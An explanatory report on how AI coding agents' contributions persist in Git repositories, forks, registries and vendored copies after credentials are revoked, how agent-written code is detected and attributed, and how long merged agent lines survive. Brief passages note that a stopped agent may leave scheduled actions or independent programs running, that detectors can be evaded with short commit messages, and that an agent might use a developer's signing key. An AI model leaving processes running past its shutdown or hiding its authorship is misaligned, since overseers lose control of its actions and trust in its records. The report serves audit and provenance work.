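# Persistence of Code Contributed by AI Agents to Shared Software Repositories

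## What stays behind when an agent loses access

An AI coding agent is a program that uses a language model to change software with little step-by-step direction. A person gives it a task, and it edits files, runs tests and submits the result to a repository, the shared store where a project keeps its code and a record of every change. Projects control agents much as they control staff, by granting and revoking credentials. Revoking credentials affects only what the agent can do next, so code the project has already accepted stays in place, and other people may have copied it to machines unknown to the project. Much of what engineers know about tracing and removing such code comes from software in general rather than from code that agents wrote.

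In a hypothetical example, a small public project on GitHub, a hosting service for repositories, publishes a library that reads log files. An agent opens a pull request, a set of proposed changes for the project's maintainers to review. It adds a 200-line parser for a new log format, one new dependency (an outside package that handles time zones) and one build workflow, a file of instructions that GitHub runs automatically whenever someone changes the code. A maintainer reads the pull request and merges it into the project's main line of development. Ninety days later, the project's owner revokes the agent's token, the secret string it used to log in. By then the project has published a release containing the parser, a university group has started its own version of the library, and a company has copied the parser file into one of its products.

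### What revocation stops

A revoked token can no longer authenticate requests to GitHub and cannot be restored, according to GitHub's *Token expiration and revocation*. The agent therefore can't use it to push more code. Expiry has the same effect and happens routinely. User tokens created by a GitHub App expire after eight hours by default, and the app then renews them. Code the agent has already pushed stays in the repository after its token expires or is revoked.

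Revoking an agent's access can also end its ability to approve pull requests. GitHub's own review agent has been able to approve them since September 2026 (GitHub, *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests*, 2026), although the feature is in preview and off until an administrator turns it on. If the agent also held a token for the service that distributes the project's packages, someone has to revoke that token separately to stop the agent from publishing releases.

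None of this affects the merged parser, because a maintainer merged it. GitHub lets its Copilot cloud agent push to only one branch (a named line of work beside the main one) and bars it from approving or merging pull requests. Code from an agent restricted this way enters the main line on the authority of a maintainer, whose permissions are still valid on day 90.

Suppose the agent had a second pull request open on the day its access was revoked. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) makes the general point that revoking a credential does not cancel a request the agent has already submitted. The proposed changes would still be on GitHub, and a maintainer could merge them on day 91 without noticing anything wrong. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) collects seventeen security advisories about related faults, all since fixed, in three agent products.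 In twelve, the product did something its approval did not cover; in five, the approval remained in force after the facts it was based on had changed. The paper proposes that the service check each approval at the instant an action takes effect and refuse the action if the approval is no longer valid. A repository that applied this check to merges could stop the one on day 91. The check would not affect the parser, because every approval was valid when the maintainer merged it.

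The build workflow is the part of the contribution that keeps running after the agent loses access. *Safe AI Evaluation*, a 2026 work on testing agents, warns that stopping an agent may leave scheduled actions, independent programs and altered configurations in operation. It also describes a task that starts when the agent's regular signal stops. A merged workflow needs no such trigger, because it runs under the project's own permissions the next time a maintainer changes the code. GitHub's *Review Copilot output* cautions that workflows can be privileged and can access secrets. By default, GitHub holds back workflows on an agent's pull request until a person with write access approves the run, but this requirement applies only before the merge.

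*AI Debris* (2026) describes the belief that retiring an AI system ends its influence as a general misconception in AI governance. Its argument is conceptual and covers much more than software. For code, how that influence persists is unusually concrete, because Git, the version-control program GitHub is built on, keeps old versions by design.

### Why a deleted line remains

Git stores a project as a few kinds of object. A blob holds the content of one file. A tree represents a directory and lists its file names and their blobs. A commit records one state of the whole project. It points to a tree and to the commit or commits before it (its parents), and it includes an author, a committer, a timestamp for each and a message. Each object's ID is a cryptographic hash of its type and contents, so any change to the contents changes the ID. Identical files therefore have the same blob ID wherever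 they are stored. When a commit alters 2 files in a project of 1,000, Git writes 2 new blobs and reuses the existing ones for the other 998.

Git never changes an object after creating it. Suppose a maintainer deletes the parser on day 95. Git writes a new tree that lacks the file and a new commit that points to this tree, with the previous commit as its parent. Git then moves the main branch to the new commit. But the previous commit still points to its own tree, and that tree still points to the parser's blob. Git may discard an object only when no chain of pointers leads to it from a branch, a tag or a local log of recent changes. The main branch still leads to the parser's blob through the parent commits, so all 200 lines remain and anyone with the repository can print them. A tag, the fixed label that projects put on a release, provides a second route to the same blob. The same is true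 when someone deletes a single line, because Git stores the file with the line and the file without it as two blobs.

A maintainer has to rewrite the history to remove the old version. Each commit's hash covers the IDs of its parents, so altering one commit alters the hash of every commit after it. GitHub's *Removing sensitive data from a repository* warns that a colleague who still has the old history can accidentally restore the removed data with an ordinary pull followed by a push.

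That colleague has the old history because cloning a Git project downloads its files together with the entire history. Git's *Distributed* describes each user as having, in effect, a full backup that could replace the main server. The clone is on the user's own disk, so they can read it or build from it without contacting the original repository. Anyone may clone a public repository without asking. If the project in the example deleted its repository, each clone would still work, and its holder could upload it elsewhere under another name.

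The merge method affects what a later search can use. GitHub's *Pull request merges* describes three methods. An ordinary merge keeps every commit from the agent's branch. A squash merge combines them into one new commit, with a message that the maintainer can edit. A rebase copies them one by one and gives each a new hash. After a squash or a rebase, the hashes from the agent's branch may not appear anywhere on the main line. A file's blob ID stays the same under all three methods if the file is merged unedited, but any edit, even of a single space, gives the file a completely different ID.

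### Copies that leave the repository

A fork, such as the university group's version in the example, is a repository that shares part of its commit history with another but is then developed separately. On GitHub a fork has its own settings, but GitHub's *Forks* explains that it shares Git data with the original and all other forks in the same network, so commits can remain accessible in the network after someone deletes the fork that introduced them. When an owner deletes a public repository, an active public fork takes its place as the head of the network.

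People can also fork a repository without GitHub's fork button, by uploading a clone to another service. Lefeuvre, Reux and colleagues (2026), in *Did You Forkget It?*, therefore count any two repositories that share a commit as forks of each other. Their example is PANDA, a program-analysis platform that split off from the machine emulator QEMU and then developed separately for over a decade. QEMU's developers fixed a serious vulnerability, CVE-2019-13164, that had been in their code since its first Git commit. PANDA had inherited the flaw with the shared history but did not receive the fix. This case doesn't involve agents, but a fork would inherit an agent's parser in the same way.

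Packages are distributed differently, through registries, which are public services such as npm for JavaScript and PyPI for Python. A project lists the packages it needs, called dependencies, by name and version in a file called a manifest, and a tool fetches them from a registry. Many projects also keep a lockfile, which records the exact versions the tool chose so that the next installation uses the same ones. In the example, one line in the manifest brings in the time-zone package, although neither the agent nor the maintainers wrote its code. The parser reaches users through the registry too, because the project's release there is an archive with its own copy of the 200 lines, and each user's tool puts another copy on that user's machine. If a user's lockfile names this release, later installations will fetch it again even after the project has deleted the parser.

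The company that copied the parser file vendored it, meaning that it put third-party code into its own repository instead of declaring a dependency. No manifest records the copy and no tool proposes an update. *File-Level Copying Is an Implicit Dependency in Open Source* (He, Mockus and colleagues, 2026) examined 690,500 instances of file copying from a random sample of commits in a very large index of public code. Only 4.3% documented an origin that a reader could recover, and the share was still only 10% among vendored libraries. The study did not separate agent-written files from others.

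### Presence, discovery and removal

It is easy to confuse three questions about the parser: whether its code is still there, whether anyone can find it, and whether anyone can remove it. In the example, the code is still in every place listed in the table, and revoking the token changes none of the entries.

| Where the parser is | Who can find it | Who can remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Current files on the main line | Anyone who can read the repository | The maintainers, with a new commit |
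| Earlier commits | Anyone who can read the history | The maintainers, by rewriting history |
| A clone on someone's disk | Its holder | Its holder |
| The university's public fork | The maintainers, through GitHub's network of forks | The fork's owner |
| The company's vendored copy | The company; outsiders only if the repository is public | The company |
| The release on the registry | Anyone | The maintainers, as far as the registry's rules allow |
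| An installed copy | The operator of the machine | The operator of the machine |

Measurements of how long merged agent code survives cover only the first row. In the lower rows, removal depends mostly on people who may never have heard of the agent, and it can be slow even when they know about a copy. One example, from He and colleagues, is gdal, a library for geographic data that carries a copy of the image library LibTIFF. Its maintainers applied a LibTIFF security fix within 3 days, but the fix took at least 61 days to reach the 20,768 repositories that depend on gdal.

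Finding agent code also depends on what the project keeps about the agent, and security papers give conflicting advice about this. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) argues that revocation alone is too weak, because a revoked identity may keep its registration and trust relationships. It recommends removing the identity completely, including from every access list that names it. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) instead proposes four states (registered, active, suspended, retired), to keep revocation distinct from deletion and preserve the audit records. For code, the second approach is safer, at least for the records, because a project can remove all of an agent's permissions and still keep the list of what it did. For example, GitHub's Copilot agent puts a link to its session logs in each commit message, but the link is of little use if the logs were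 deleted with the account.

### Internal repositories

A company that keeps its code private is in a better position, mainly because it knows who has access. Owners of a private repository on GitHub can forbid forking. If they allow it, deleting the repository also deletes its private forks, and removing a person's access deletes that person's forks. However, GitHub notes that forks in other organisations may survive the removal of a person's access, and local clones always do, so the company has to make sure that people who leave delete their copies.

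Search is also easier on a GitHub server that a company runs itself. Given the hash of the commit that introduced the parser, an administrator can run a command that lists every branch, tag, pull request and fork on the server that still leads to it. The server can permanently delete the commit only after the administrator has cleared all of these references. The command does not search employees' laptops, and it will not find a copy of the file that someone committed separately to an unrelated repository.

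Control over builds and deployment probably makes the larger difference. If a company builds all its software with one system that records what went into each product, its engineers can list the services that contain the parser, rebuild them without it, and replace the running versions on their own schedule. The maintainers of a public library can only publish a corrected release and wait for users to install it. The company's advantage depends on the quality of its records, and it loses much of that advantage if each team builds and deploys in its own way.

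A company can also lose its advantage by publishing the repository later. According to GitHub's *What happens to forks when a repository is deleted or changes visibility?*, written for a server version that GitHub discontinued in June 2026, making a private repository public exposes all its commits to everyone, including those pushed only to its private forks. An agent's abandoned, unmerged draft on such a fork would become public too.

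## Identifying and counting the code that agents wrote

A Git commit has no field for the program that produced its lines. A repository owner who revokes an agent's token and wants to list everything the agent contributed must rely on indirect signs, such as an account name or a phrase in a commit message. Agent-attributed code is code that such metadata links to an agent. The metadata doesn't prove who wrote each line, and developers can remove it or never add it. Counts of agent code therefore depend heavily on where researchers look.

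### Four kinds of trace

In *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, Khosravani and Mockus (2026) searched World of Code, an index of more than 180 million Git repositories, for traces of coding agents. Some agents commit under their own account, with a fixed email address that a search can match exactly. Others leave a signature in the commit message, often as a trailer, which is a structured line at the end. Claude Code, Anthropic's agent, adds a trailer that begins with Co-Authored-By and names Claude. Aider, an open-source tool, instead appends its name to the developer's name in the author field. Some tools leave almost nothing in the commits, so the only evidence is a configuration file in the repository, such as CLAUDE.md, which holds instructions for Claude Code.

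The table gives an example of each from the index's April 2026 snapshot, which covers commits since December 2025. The last column shows how many matches were correct in a sample that Khosravani and Mockus checked by hand.

| Trace | What a search matches | Example | Correct matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bot account | The agent's email address | OpenHands: 25,676 commits | 100% |
| Message signature | Text in the commit message | Replit: 314,779 commits | 90.5% |
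| Author-name suffix | A tag on the developer's name | Aider: 196,132 commits | 86.8% |
| Configuration file only | A file with a known name | Claude: 21,078 projects | 92.0% |

Each sample held between 38 and 95 items, so the percentages are rough. Some of the false matches in the name search were people named Claude. A correct match for a configuration file means only that the file is genuine, which shows that somebody set up the agent. Of the 21,078 projects with a Claude file, 63.6% also had at least one commit with a Claude account or signature. The others may have used the agent without leaving a trace in the commits, or may not have used it at all.

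The number of Claude Code commits found depends heavily on which trace researchers search for. In the October 2025 snapshot, a search for the bot account alone found 28,154 commits, or 3.3% of the 850,157 found by all methods together, because Claude Code usually commits under the developer's name and identifies itself only in the message. Searching by account alone would have ranked it fifth among agents instead of second. Khosravani and Mockus call the larger total a lower bound because nobody knows how many commits carry no trace. The total probably also includes some false matches. In the same snapshot, only 75.0% of the message signatures they checked were correct, although that rate pools several agents and may not hold for Claude Code.

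A small mistake in a search pattern can have an even larger effect. The first pattern for Replit, a service for building applications, matched 4 commits in the October 2025 snapshot because it missed another standard line that Replit adds to its commit messages. Including that line raised the count to 312,705.

### Why pull requests and commits show different agents

Much of the research on agents in public projects uses AIDev, a dataset of 932,791 pull requests from 116,211 GitHub repositories, which runs to the end of July 2025. According to *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (2025), the dataset assigns each pull request to one of five agents based on the bot account that opened it, a prefix in the branch name such as "copilot/", or a phrase in the description such as "Co-Authored-By: Claude". *AIDev* (2026) describes a smaller part of the dataset that adds commits,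 file changes and review comments for projects with more than 100 stars, GitHub's measure of popularity. Most pull requests in this part came from OpenAI's Codex, as in the full dataset. *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026) reports 21,799 from Codex and 459 from Claude Code, out of 33,596.

Khosravani and Mockus compare the full AIDev counts with their own commit counts for the same five agents. The commit counts cover a few more months, but the differences are far too large for the extra months to explain.

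| Agent | Pull requests in AIDev | Commits in World of Code |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 814,522 | 843 |
| GitHub Copilot | 50,447 | 1,127,201 |
| Cursor | 32,941 | 0 |
| Devin | 29,744 | 215,998 |
| Claude Code | 5,137 | 850,157 |

The two counts differ because agents' code reaches the main branch in different ways. Codex and Cursor typically work on a remote server and open a pull request, which the maintainer squashes into a single new commit. The agent's name remains on the GitHub pull request, but the squash removes it from the Git history. Claude Code usually runs on a developer's machine and commits there directly, with its trailer in the commit message and often without a pull request. Copilot and Devin appear in both counts because they open pull requests and also commit under their own accounts.

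The two methods also find different projects. Between December 2024 and July 2025, AIDev recorded Claude Code in 1,915 repositories and the commit search found it in 7,102. AIDev missed 79% of the repositories that the commit search found. For Codex, the commit search found 37 of the 84,704 repositories that AIDev had recorded.

The type of work also differs between pull requests and commits. Among Devin's pull requests with a recognisable type, 45% added features and 27% fixed bugs, while among its commits 21% added features and 46% fixed bugs. Claims about what agents do in open source may therefore reflect where researchers looked more than how the agents behave.

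The owner of a single project should search both the commit history and the pull requests. In the log parser example, a squash merge may have left no mention of the agent on the main branch, but the owner could still list the pull requests that the agent's account opened and follow each to the commit that merged it. This works only while the project stays on GitHub, because a clone does not include the pull requests.

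### Declared use in widely used packages

Total counts are a poor guide to the code that most software relies on. Commits to 5,682 GitHub repositories that hold the most-depended-on packages of sixteen registries are a better guide. In August 2025, 0.48% of these commits had an explicit marker of AI involvement, such as an agent's account or a trailer. By July 2026 the share was 5.32%. Over the whole year it was 2.93%, or 17,279 of 589,798 commits, excluding merge commits.

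Nearly all of the growth came from developers who declared that a tool had helped them. The share of commits made under an agent's own account barely changed, from 0.40% to 0.41%. Ten repositories produced 40.8% of the declarations, while the median active repository had none. The measured share also depends on which projects are sampled. In the first half of 2026, agent accounts and co-author trailers appeared on 3.57% of commits in this set, but on 0.54% in a group of fifteen large, long-established projects.

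These percentages are lower bounds because a commit counts only if it has an explicit marker. Agent code that a developer commits without one looks the same as handwritten code. The count also missed declarations in Git notes, which Git stores apart from the commits. And 125 of the repositories contained instruction files for coding agents but had no declared commits all year, though in some of them, developers may never have used the agent they had set up.

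It is usually impossible to know how far such a minimum falls below the true count, but one project allows a check. *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP* = RE* (2026) describes a repository of computer-checked mathematics in which language models produced all 2,778 commits. Only 788 of them (28.4%) name an agent as author or co-author, so a search by marker would have missed more than 70%. In the early months, the agents ran on the researchers' own machines and used the Git identity already set up there, so their commits were recorded under human names. Other projects will differ, and there is no good way to extrapolate from this one. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) reports that a preregistered attempt to estimate the share of agent code outside the commits with trailers produced no estimate.

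Vendors' attribution settings also make agent code harder to count. Horikawa, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Agent or Human?* that Claude Code lets users replace its attribution with any text and that Cursor lets them turn its trailer off. Microsoft changed the default for naming Copilot as a co-author in three consecutive releases of its Visual Studio Code editor. Declared agent code can therefore jump because developers use agents more, because they disclose more, or because a vendor changed a default. The rise from 0.48% to 5.32% probably reflects more use, but how much more is uncertain.

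### Auditing the labels

A pull request under an agent's name may contain code that a person wrote, because a developer can push further commits to the agent's branch or rewrite most of the change before merging. *Will It Survive?* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) checked for this in a random sample of 325 merged pull requests that AIDev attributes to agents. The first author read the commits that changed source files, ignoring trivial edits such as whitespace. A second person independently labelled 100 of the 325, and the two agreed closely (Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, was 0.85).

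The agent made every substantive change in 218 of the pull requests (67.1%). Both the agent and a person made substantive changes in another 71 (21.8%). A person made all the substantive changes in 20 (6.2%), and 16 (4.9%) were unclear. The agent thus made substantive changes in 88.9% of the sample. The labels were most reliable for Devin. Among the audited pull requests that entered the paper's main analysis, Devin had made substantive changes in 98.4% of the ones labeled as its work, compared with 82.8% for the other four agents combined.

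These results support using AIDev to compare groups of pull requests, but not to attribute every line in a labelled request to the agent. The audit's raters worked from the commit history, so they would probably have counted an agent's output as human work if a developer had pasted it into their own commit.

The dataset's human labels contain errors too. In *AgenTag*, Ghaleb (2026) searched the 6,618 pull requests that AIDev lists as human and found explicit signs of an AI tool in 334 (5.0%). The search counted only markers specific to AI tools, because people also use co-author trailers to credit each other. The agent and human groups therefore overlap somewhat, which would tend to make any real difference between their code look smaller.

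### Attribution by style

An agent that leaves no marker might still be identifiable from patterns in its pull requests. Ghaleb's *Fingerprinting AI Coding Agents on GitHub* (2026) tested this on 33,580 pull requests from five agents. It represented each request as 41 numbers, such as the length of the description, the number of files changed and the density of comments in the code. It then used labelled examples to train a program to recognize which patterns each agent tends to produce.

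The program reached an F1 score of 97.2% on pull requests that were not used to train it. F1 combines precision, the share of the program's answers that are right, with recall, the share of an agent's pull requests that it finds. The score was high partly because Codex made up 65% of the data and was easy to recognise. For Claude Code, the rarest agent, recall was only 57%. The test also contained no human pull requests, so it shows only that the program can tell known agents apart, which is easier than finding agent code among human code.

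AgenTag, Ghaleb's later system, includes human pull requests. Before it analyzes style, it removes obvious markers (trailers, links to the agent's website, standard templates and mentions of the agent's name). It then maps each pull request to a point in an abstract space where requests from the same agent lie close together, and assigns a new request to the agent whose average point is nearest. A request far from all the averages may come from an unknown agent.

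With the markers removed, AgenTag still identified the five agents with a weighted F1 of 0.96, or 0.84 if each agent counts equally. Removing the markers lowered F1 only slightly for most agents, but Claude Code's fell from 0.72 to 0.45 in a version that used only text. On a sample with equal numbers of agent and human requests, AgenTag distinguished the two with an F1 of 0.89.

The ability to tell agents apart comes almost entirely from how they describe their changes. The code alone gave an F1 of 0.59, and adding it to the text did not help. Trailers left in the data can distort the measurement, because they turn one-line messages into longer ones. In the raw data, 84% of Devin's commit messages ran over several lines, but only 28% did once the markers were removed. The fingerprinting paper had described Codex as writing long, multiline messages, but with markers removed and the direction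 of each difference measured, Codex's messages were the shortest of the five agents'.

An equal mix of human and agent work is also unrealistic. Horikawa and colleagues collected 7.8 million commits from 1,226 repositories and tested detectors on single commits with the agents' markers hidden. They set the share of agent commits at 5.9%, the proportion they had observed carrying a marker in established projects. Their best detector had a precision of 33.2% and a recall of 49.7%. In a project with 10,000 commits, 590 of them by agents, it would flag about 880. Roughly 290 of those would be agent commits, and the other 590 would be labelled human. Some of these could be undisclosed agent work, since a human label here means only that the commit had no recognised marker.

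The detectors relied mostly on length. The typical Claude Code message had 73 words, compared with 10 for a human message in the same projects. When the researchers compared Claude Code and human commits of similar size, one detector fell almost to chance, ranking the agent's commit above the human one in about 54% of pairs. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol, a large language model, did about as well as the simpler detectors on a smaller sample, so a more capable model doesn't obviously solve the problem.

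Detection is even worse for agents that a detector has never seen. When Horikawa and colleagues left Claude Code out of the training data and kept the threshold that suited other agents, the detector found 0.5% of its commits. Accuracy can also change when the detector stays the same. For Copilot, it dropped sharply over ten months and then recovered, apparently because fewer of Copilot's messages followed a familiar template while accuracy was low. A developer who wants to avoid detection can tell the agent to write short, plain messages.

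A detector like this can help a maintainer decide which commits to look at first. It is much less useful for tracing code that has spread, because nearly all of the stylistic evidence is in the pull request and the commit message. Someone who copies the parser file into another repository takes only the code, on which detectors are least accurate.

### Provenance records

The alternative is to create a provenance record while the agent is working, which stores the agent, model, session and person that produced a change. agentdiff is an open-source tool that makes such records. Suppose the agent in the example had written its parser on a developer's machine with agentdiff installed.

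The tool adds small scripts, called hooks, to the agent and to Git. Each time the agent edits a file, a hook writes the time, agent, model, session, file, line numbers and roughly the first 100 characters of the prompt to a local log. When the developer commits, another hook compares this log with the changes in the commit and turns the matching entries into a record. When the developer pushes the branch, the tool uploads the record to an area of the same GitHub repository outside the ordinary branches. After the merge, an automated job adds it to a permanent store there.

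A developer can set up a key that agentdiff uses to sign each record, and colleagues can check the signature against a public key in the repository. A valid signature shows that nobody has changed the record since it was signed with the developer's key. It doesn't prove who wrote the code, although the tool's documentation claims that provenance does. The signature covers whatever the hook recorded, even if the record is incomplete. The signing key is an ordinary file in the developer's home directory, so an agent running under the same account might be able to use it.

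*Lore* (2026) describes git-ai, which links each AI-written line to the agent, the model and the full transcript of the prompts. *Tracybot* (2026) presents a tool that follows lines through later edits. If a developer reformats a block or renames a variable, the block keeps its agent label as long as the old and new versions are similar enough. The tool marks a record "superseded" once none of its lines remain in the current files. Superseded records are still useful for searching old releases, because their lines remain in the history and perhaps in many copies.

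Detailed records can expose business information or passwords. Anyone who can read the repository can read the prompt excerpts that agentdiff uploads, though the tool can leave prompts out. Storing summaries instead may lose the important part. *Bridging the Gap on AI-Assisted Scientific Software Development Through Transparency and Traceability* (2026) describes a project that attached readable session logs to its commits. The AI-written summaries of those logs shortened or obscured the agent's decisions.

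A common format would let one tool read another's records. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) cites the Agent Trace specification of January 2026, and agentdiff writes its records in version 0.1 of that format. The paper also cites SLSA, an older specification for supply-chain records. SLSA provenance describes how a build system produced a package from its source. It can connect a release to a commit, but a separate record has to show whether an agent wrote the lines in that commit.

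### What merging and copying do to a record

A record is useful only if someone can still connect it to the code. Squash merging can break that connection. A trailer survives only if the maintainer keeps it in the new commit message. Tracybot stores its information in Git notes, short texts attached to a commit without changing its hash, and a note on the old commit does not automatically apply to the new one after a squash. agentdiff gives each record its own identifier, and its documentation states that records therefore survive squashing and rebasing. The identifier keeps the record from getting lost, but if later edits have moved the lines, someone still has to work out which lines the record describes.

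Copying separates code from the records of its authorship more thoroughly. An ordinary clone does not include Git notes or agentdiff's separate storage area unless the user asks for them. A release archive normally contains the project's files without any Git data. A company that copies the parser into its own codebase gets only the file. The study of file copying by He and colleagues found that few projects document where such files came from.

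A project can prepare for this by storing the blob ID of each file an agent changed, along with the merge commit and the releases that included it. The owner could then search other repositories for identical copies even where all the agent's metadata is missing. This would find the vendored parser if the company had not edited it and its repository was open to search. The owner would have to search for similar code to find an edited copy.

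### Disclosure rules

These records exist only if contributors make them, so some projects require people to disclose their use of AI tools. Such rules are hard to enforce after the fact. Horikawa and colleagues describe a pull request to an open-source media player that changed 95 files and added 8,770 lines. The maintainer closed it as likely AI-generated. The contributor replied that they had used AI tools only for autocompletion, and the commits contained no agent marker that could resolve the dispute.

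Horikawa and colleagues recommend that projects require a trailer and check for it automatically when a pull request arrives. With agentdiff, a project can use a stricter check that fails if a change has no attribution, a record lacks a signature, or agents wrote more than a set share of the lines. These checks can confirm that a declaration is present and correctly formatted, but they cannot detect a contributor who runs an agent without the hooks and presents the result as their own work.

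Disclosure may also improve code review. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* describes a laboratory study in which 28 developers were poor at recognising machine-generated code by eye. When they knew code was generated, they checked it more carefully and repaired it better. The study used short fragments, so the effect on a 200-line parser is less certain, but the finding is a reason to put the label where reviewers will see it.

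Identifying the agent that wrote code does not determine who is responsible for it. The scientific software project in *Bridging the Gap* treats the person who directs the work as the author, however much of it an agent wrote. Its quality standard requires someone other than the author to verify each change, so a developer who gives an agent a task cannot also sign off on the result, as they could if the project counted the agent as the author.

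## How long merged agent code stays unchanged

In studies so far, most merged agent lines stay unchanged for at least several months, though researchers disagree about whether they last longer than human lines. Researchers measure this by following lines from pull requests labelled as an agent's through later commits. Much of this work responds to a worry about wasted code. GitClear, a company that analyses repositories, had reported that the share of lines reverted or updated within two weeks of being written rose as AI assistants spread. If agents' code followed that pattern, ordinary maintenance would soon replace much of it, and a project that revoked an agent's token would have little of that agent's code left to trace.

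### Following a line through later commits

The studies use survival analysis, a branch of statistics for measuring the time until an event. They measure the time from when a maintainer merges a line of code to the first later commit on the main branch that changes or deletes it. Many lines are still unchanged when a study ends. Statisticians call these lines censored, because only their minimum lifespan is known.

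The Kaplan-Meier estimator deals with censoring by counting each line only while it is under observation. It estimates S(t), the probability that a line is still unchanged t days after the merge:

$$\hat{S}(t)=\prod_{t_i\le t}\left(1-\frac{d_i}{n_i}\right)$$

Here d_i is the number of lines that change on day t_i, and n_i is the number of lines still unchanged and under observation just before that day. Suppose a study follows ten lines. Two change on day 10, and three others are only 20 days old when the study ends. One of the remaining five changes on day 30. The estimated share of lines still unchanged after day 30 is (1 − 2/10) × (1 − 1/5), or 64%. Leaving out the three censored lines would give 57%, and treating them as permanent would give 70%.

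To compare two groups, researchers usually estimate a hazard ratio. The hazard is the rate at which lines that are still unchanged begin to change at a given moment. Rahman and colleagues, in *Will It Survive?*, model it with a Cox regression:

$$h_r(t)=h_{0,r}(t)\,\exp\big(\beta_1 A+\beta_2\log(1+L)+\beta_3\log(1+F)\big)$$

A is 1 for an agent's line and 0 for a human one, L is the number of lines the pull request added, and F is the number of source files it changed. Each repository r has its own baseline hazard, so the model compares an agent's lines only with human lines in the same project. The hazard ratio is exp(β₁). If 100 of every 10,000 human lines that are unchanged at the start of a week change during it, a ratio of 0.8 means about 80 of every 10,000 such agent lines change. A 95% confidence interval that includes 1 means the data are compatible with no difference.

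Whether agent code appears more or less durable than human code can depend on whether researchers count by line or by pull request. Suppose a project merges ten pull requests from people and ten from an agent. Each human request adds 100 lines, 25 of which later change. One agent request adds 1,000 lines, 50 of which later change. The other nine add 10 lines each, and 5 lines in each later change. Counted by line, 95 of the agent's 1,090 lines change (8.7%), compared with 25% of the human lines, so the agent's code looks more durable. If each pull request counts equally, the average share that changes is 45.5% for the agent and 25% for people, so the agent's code looks less durable. Counting by line suits an owner who wants to know how much of an agent's code is left, while equal weighting is better for judging what usually happens to one of its pull requests.

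### Agent and human lines in the same projects

The November 2026 version of *Will It Survive?* covers 648,959 lines from 2,794 merged pull requests in 215 repositories, all taken from the AIDev dataset. The researchers followed each line from its merge to the end of 2025, a period of at least five months. They left out vendored and generated files because rebuilding such a file changes all its lines at once. They grouped Copilot, Codex, Cursor and Claude Code as supervised assistants, whose tasks a developer starts and reviews. They treated Devin separately because its maker markets it as an autonomous engineer.

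| Lines from | Pull requests | Changed, each pull request equal | Changed, each line equal | Hazard ratio, each pull request equal (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised assistants | 1,055 | 24.1% | 23.3% | 0.76 (0.65–0.87) |
| Devin | 412 | 38.0% | 23.6% | 0.95 (0.82–1.11) |
| People | 1,327 | 34.5% | 30.1% | |

For all agents together, the hazard ratio was 0.83 (0.75–0.93), so agent lines changed later than human lines in the same projects. The difference came mainly from Copilot and Codex. When every line was counted equally, the difference was no longer statistically significant (0.91, 0.69–1.20). In Devin's row, as in the made-up example, agent lines changed more often than human lines by one count and less often by the other.

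Agent and human lines changed at practically the same rate in the first two weeks after a merge (a hazard ratio of 1.01). The gap appeared later, with a ratio of 0.85 from the end of those two weeks until day 90 and 0.65 afterwards. Within 14 days, the period GitClear had used, 9.6% of human lines had changed, compared with 8.3% for the supervised assistants and 12.0% for Devin. These figures are hard to reconcile with the idea that projects merge agent code only to throw it away.

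It is less certain that agent code lasts longer. Maintainers merged the typical supervised-assistant pull request in June 2025 and the typical human one in April, so the two groups went through different phases of their projects. When Rahman and colleagues compared only code merged into the same repository in the same month, the hazard ratio for supervised assistants was 0.96, with a wide interval (0.74–1.24) because few months had both kinds of code. The assistants also wrote more test code, which tends to change later than other code. Accounting for the files' type and history removed about a quarter of the overall difference between agent and human lines.

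A simple model that used only a file's size and its number of recent changes predicted later changes to files that agents had worked on better than models trained on the code itself. Its AUC was 0.78, compared with 0.70 for the best of the others, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agent code in a file with few recent changes is therefore likely to stay there.

### Two studies with different answers

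Xia and Miller (2026), in *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, followed commits from May 2025 to May 2026 in 182 repositories where agents had been active for months. They treated all agents as one group and, like Rahman and colleagues, compared code within projects. They found no clear difference between agent and human code (hazard ratio 1.11, 0.85–1.45). In the raw totals, 75.8% of agent lines and 65.6% of human lines were still unchanged at the end, but the agent lines were younger on average and had had less time to change.

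Projects also varied widely around the average. Agent lines changed much sooner than human lines in some projects and much later in others. Xia and Miller could explain only a small part of this variation, though agent code tended to change sooner in projects that merged more pull requests without review.

In *Investigating Autonomous Agent Contributions in the Wild*, Popescu, Gros and colleagues (2026) found more churn in agent code than in human code. They collected about 110,000 pull requests from June to August 2025, including work by Google's Jules, and checked the lines from each pull request's first commit after three days, one week and three weeks. Human commits kept all their lines more often than commits from any of the five agents, although the differences were small. The last check was also too early to show the advantage for agents that Rahman and colleagues saw after 90 days.

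The three teams studied different projects and differed in which lines they followed, for how long, and how they counted them. Readers cannot tell from the published results alone how much of the difference in findings comes from the projects and how much from the methods.

### Eighty-eight analyses of the same lines

*Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) tested how much such choices matter. It reports 88 survival analyses of the pull requests from *Will It Survive?*, an earlier study by the same researchers. The analyses differed in how they tracked a line, which files they included, what they counted as one unit, what they treated as a change, and whether they compared code within projects or across all of them.

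Some earlier tools track a line by its number in the file, so they wrongly record a change when somebody inserts code above it or renames the file. One of the researchers checked 299 lines by hand. An estimated 35.9% of the changes reported by line number were real, compared with 98.7% for a method that follows the line itself through moves and renames, and 93.3% for the method used in *Will It Survive?*

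The choice of which files to count can affect the results even more. The share of human lines that changed was 46.5% with vendored and generated files and 25.0% without them. Most of the extra lines came from one bundled file in a human pull request. In comparisons across projects, including such files lowered the hazard ratios for both agent groups from about 0.9 to below 0.4, which would make agent code look much more durable.

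A single pull request had a similar effect on Devin's results. It added 36,537 lines to pdfme, a library for making PDF files. These were 41.7% of all the Devin lines in the data, and only 4.8% of them changed. Across projects, Devin's hazard ratio was 0.90 when each line counted equally, 1.19 when each pull request did, and 1.56 when each block of consecutive lines did. Removing the pdfme pull request raised the 0.90 to 1.42.

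Another problem is that lines in the same project often change together. For example, one commit can alter thousands of lines when a developer runs a formatting tool. Treating each line as independent evidence made the confidence intervals about 50 times too narrow. The interval for Devin's ratio of 0.90 was 0.88–0.91 under that assumption, but widened to 0.43–1.89 when the researchers clustered the errors by repository to account for lines changing together.

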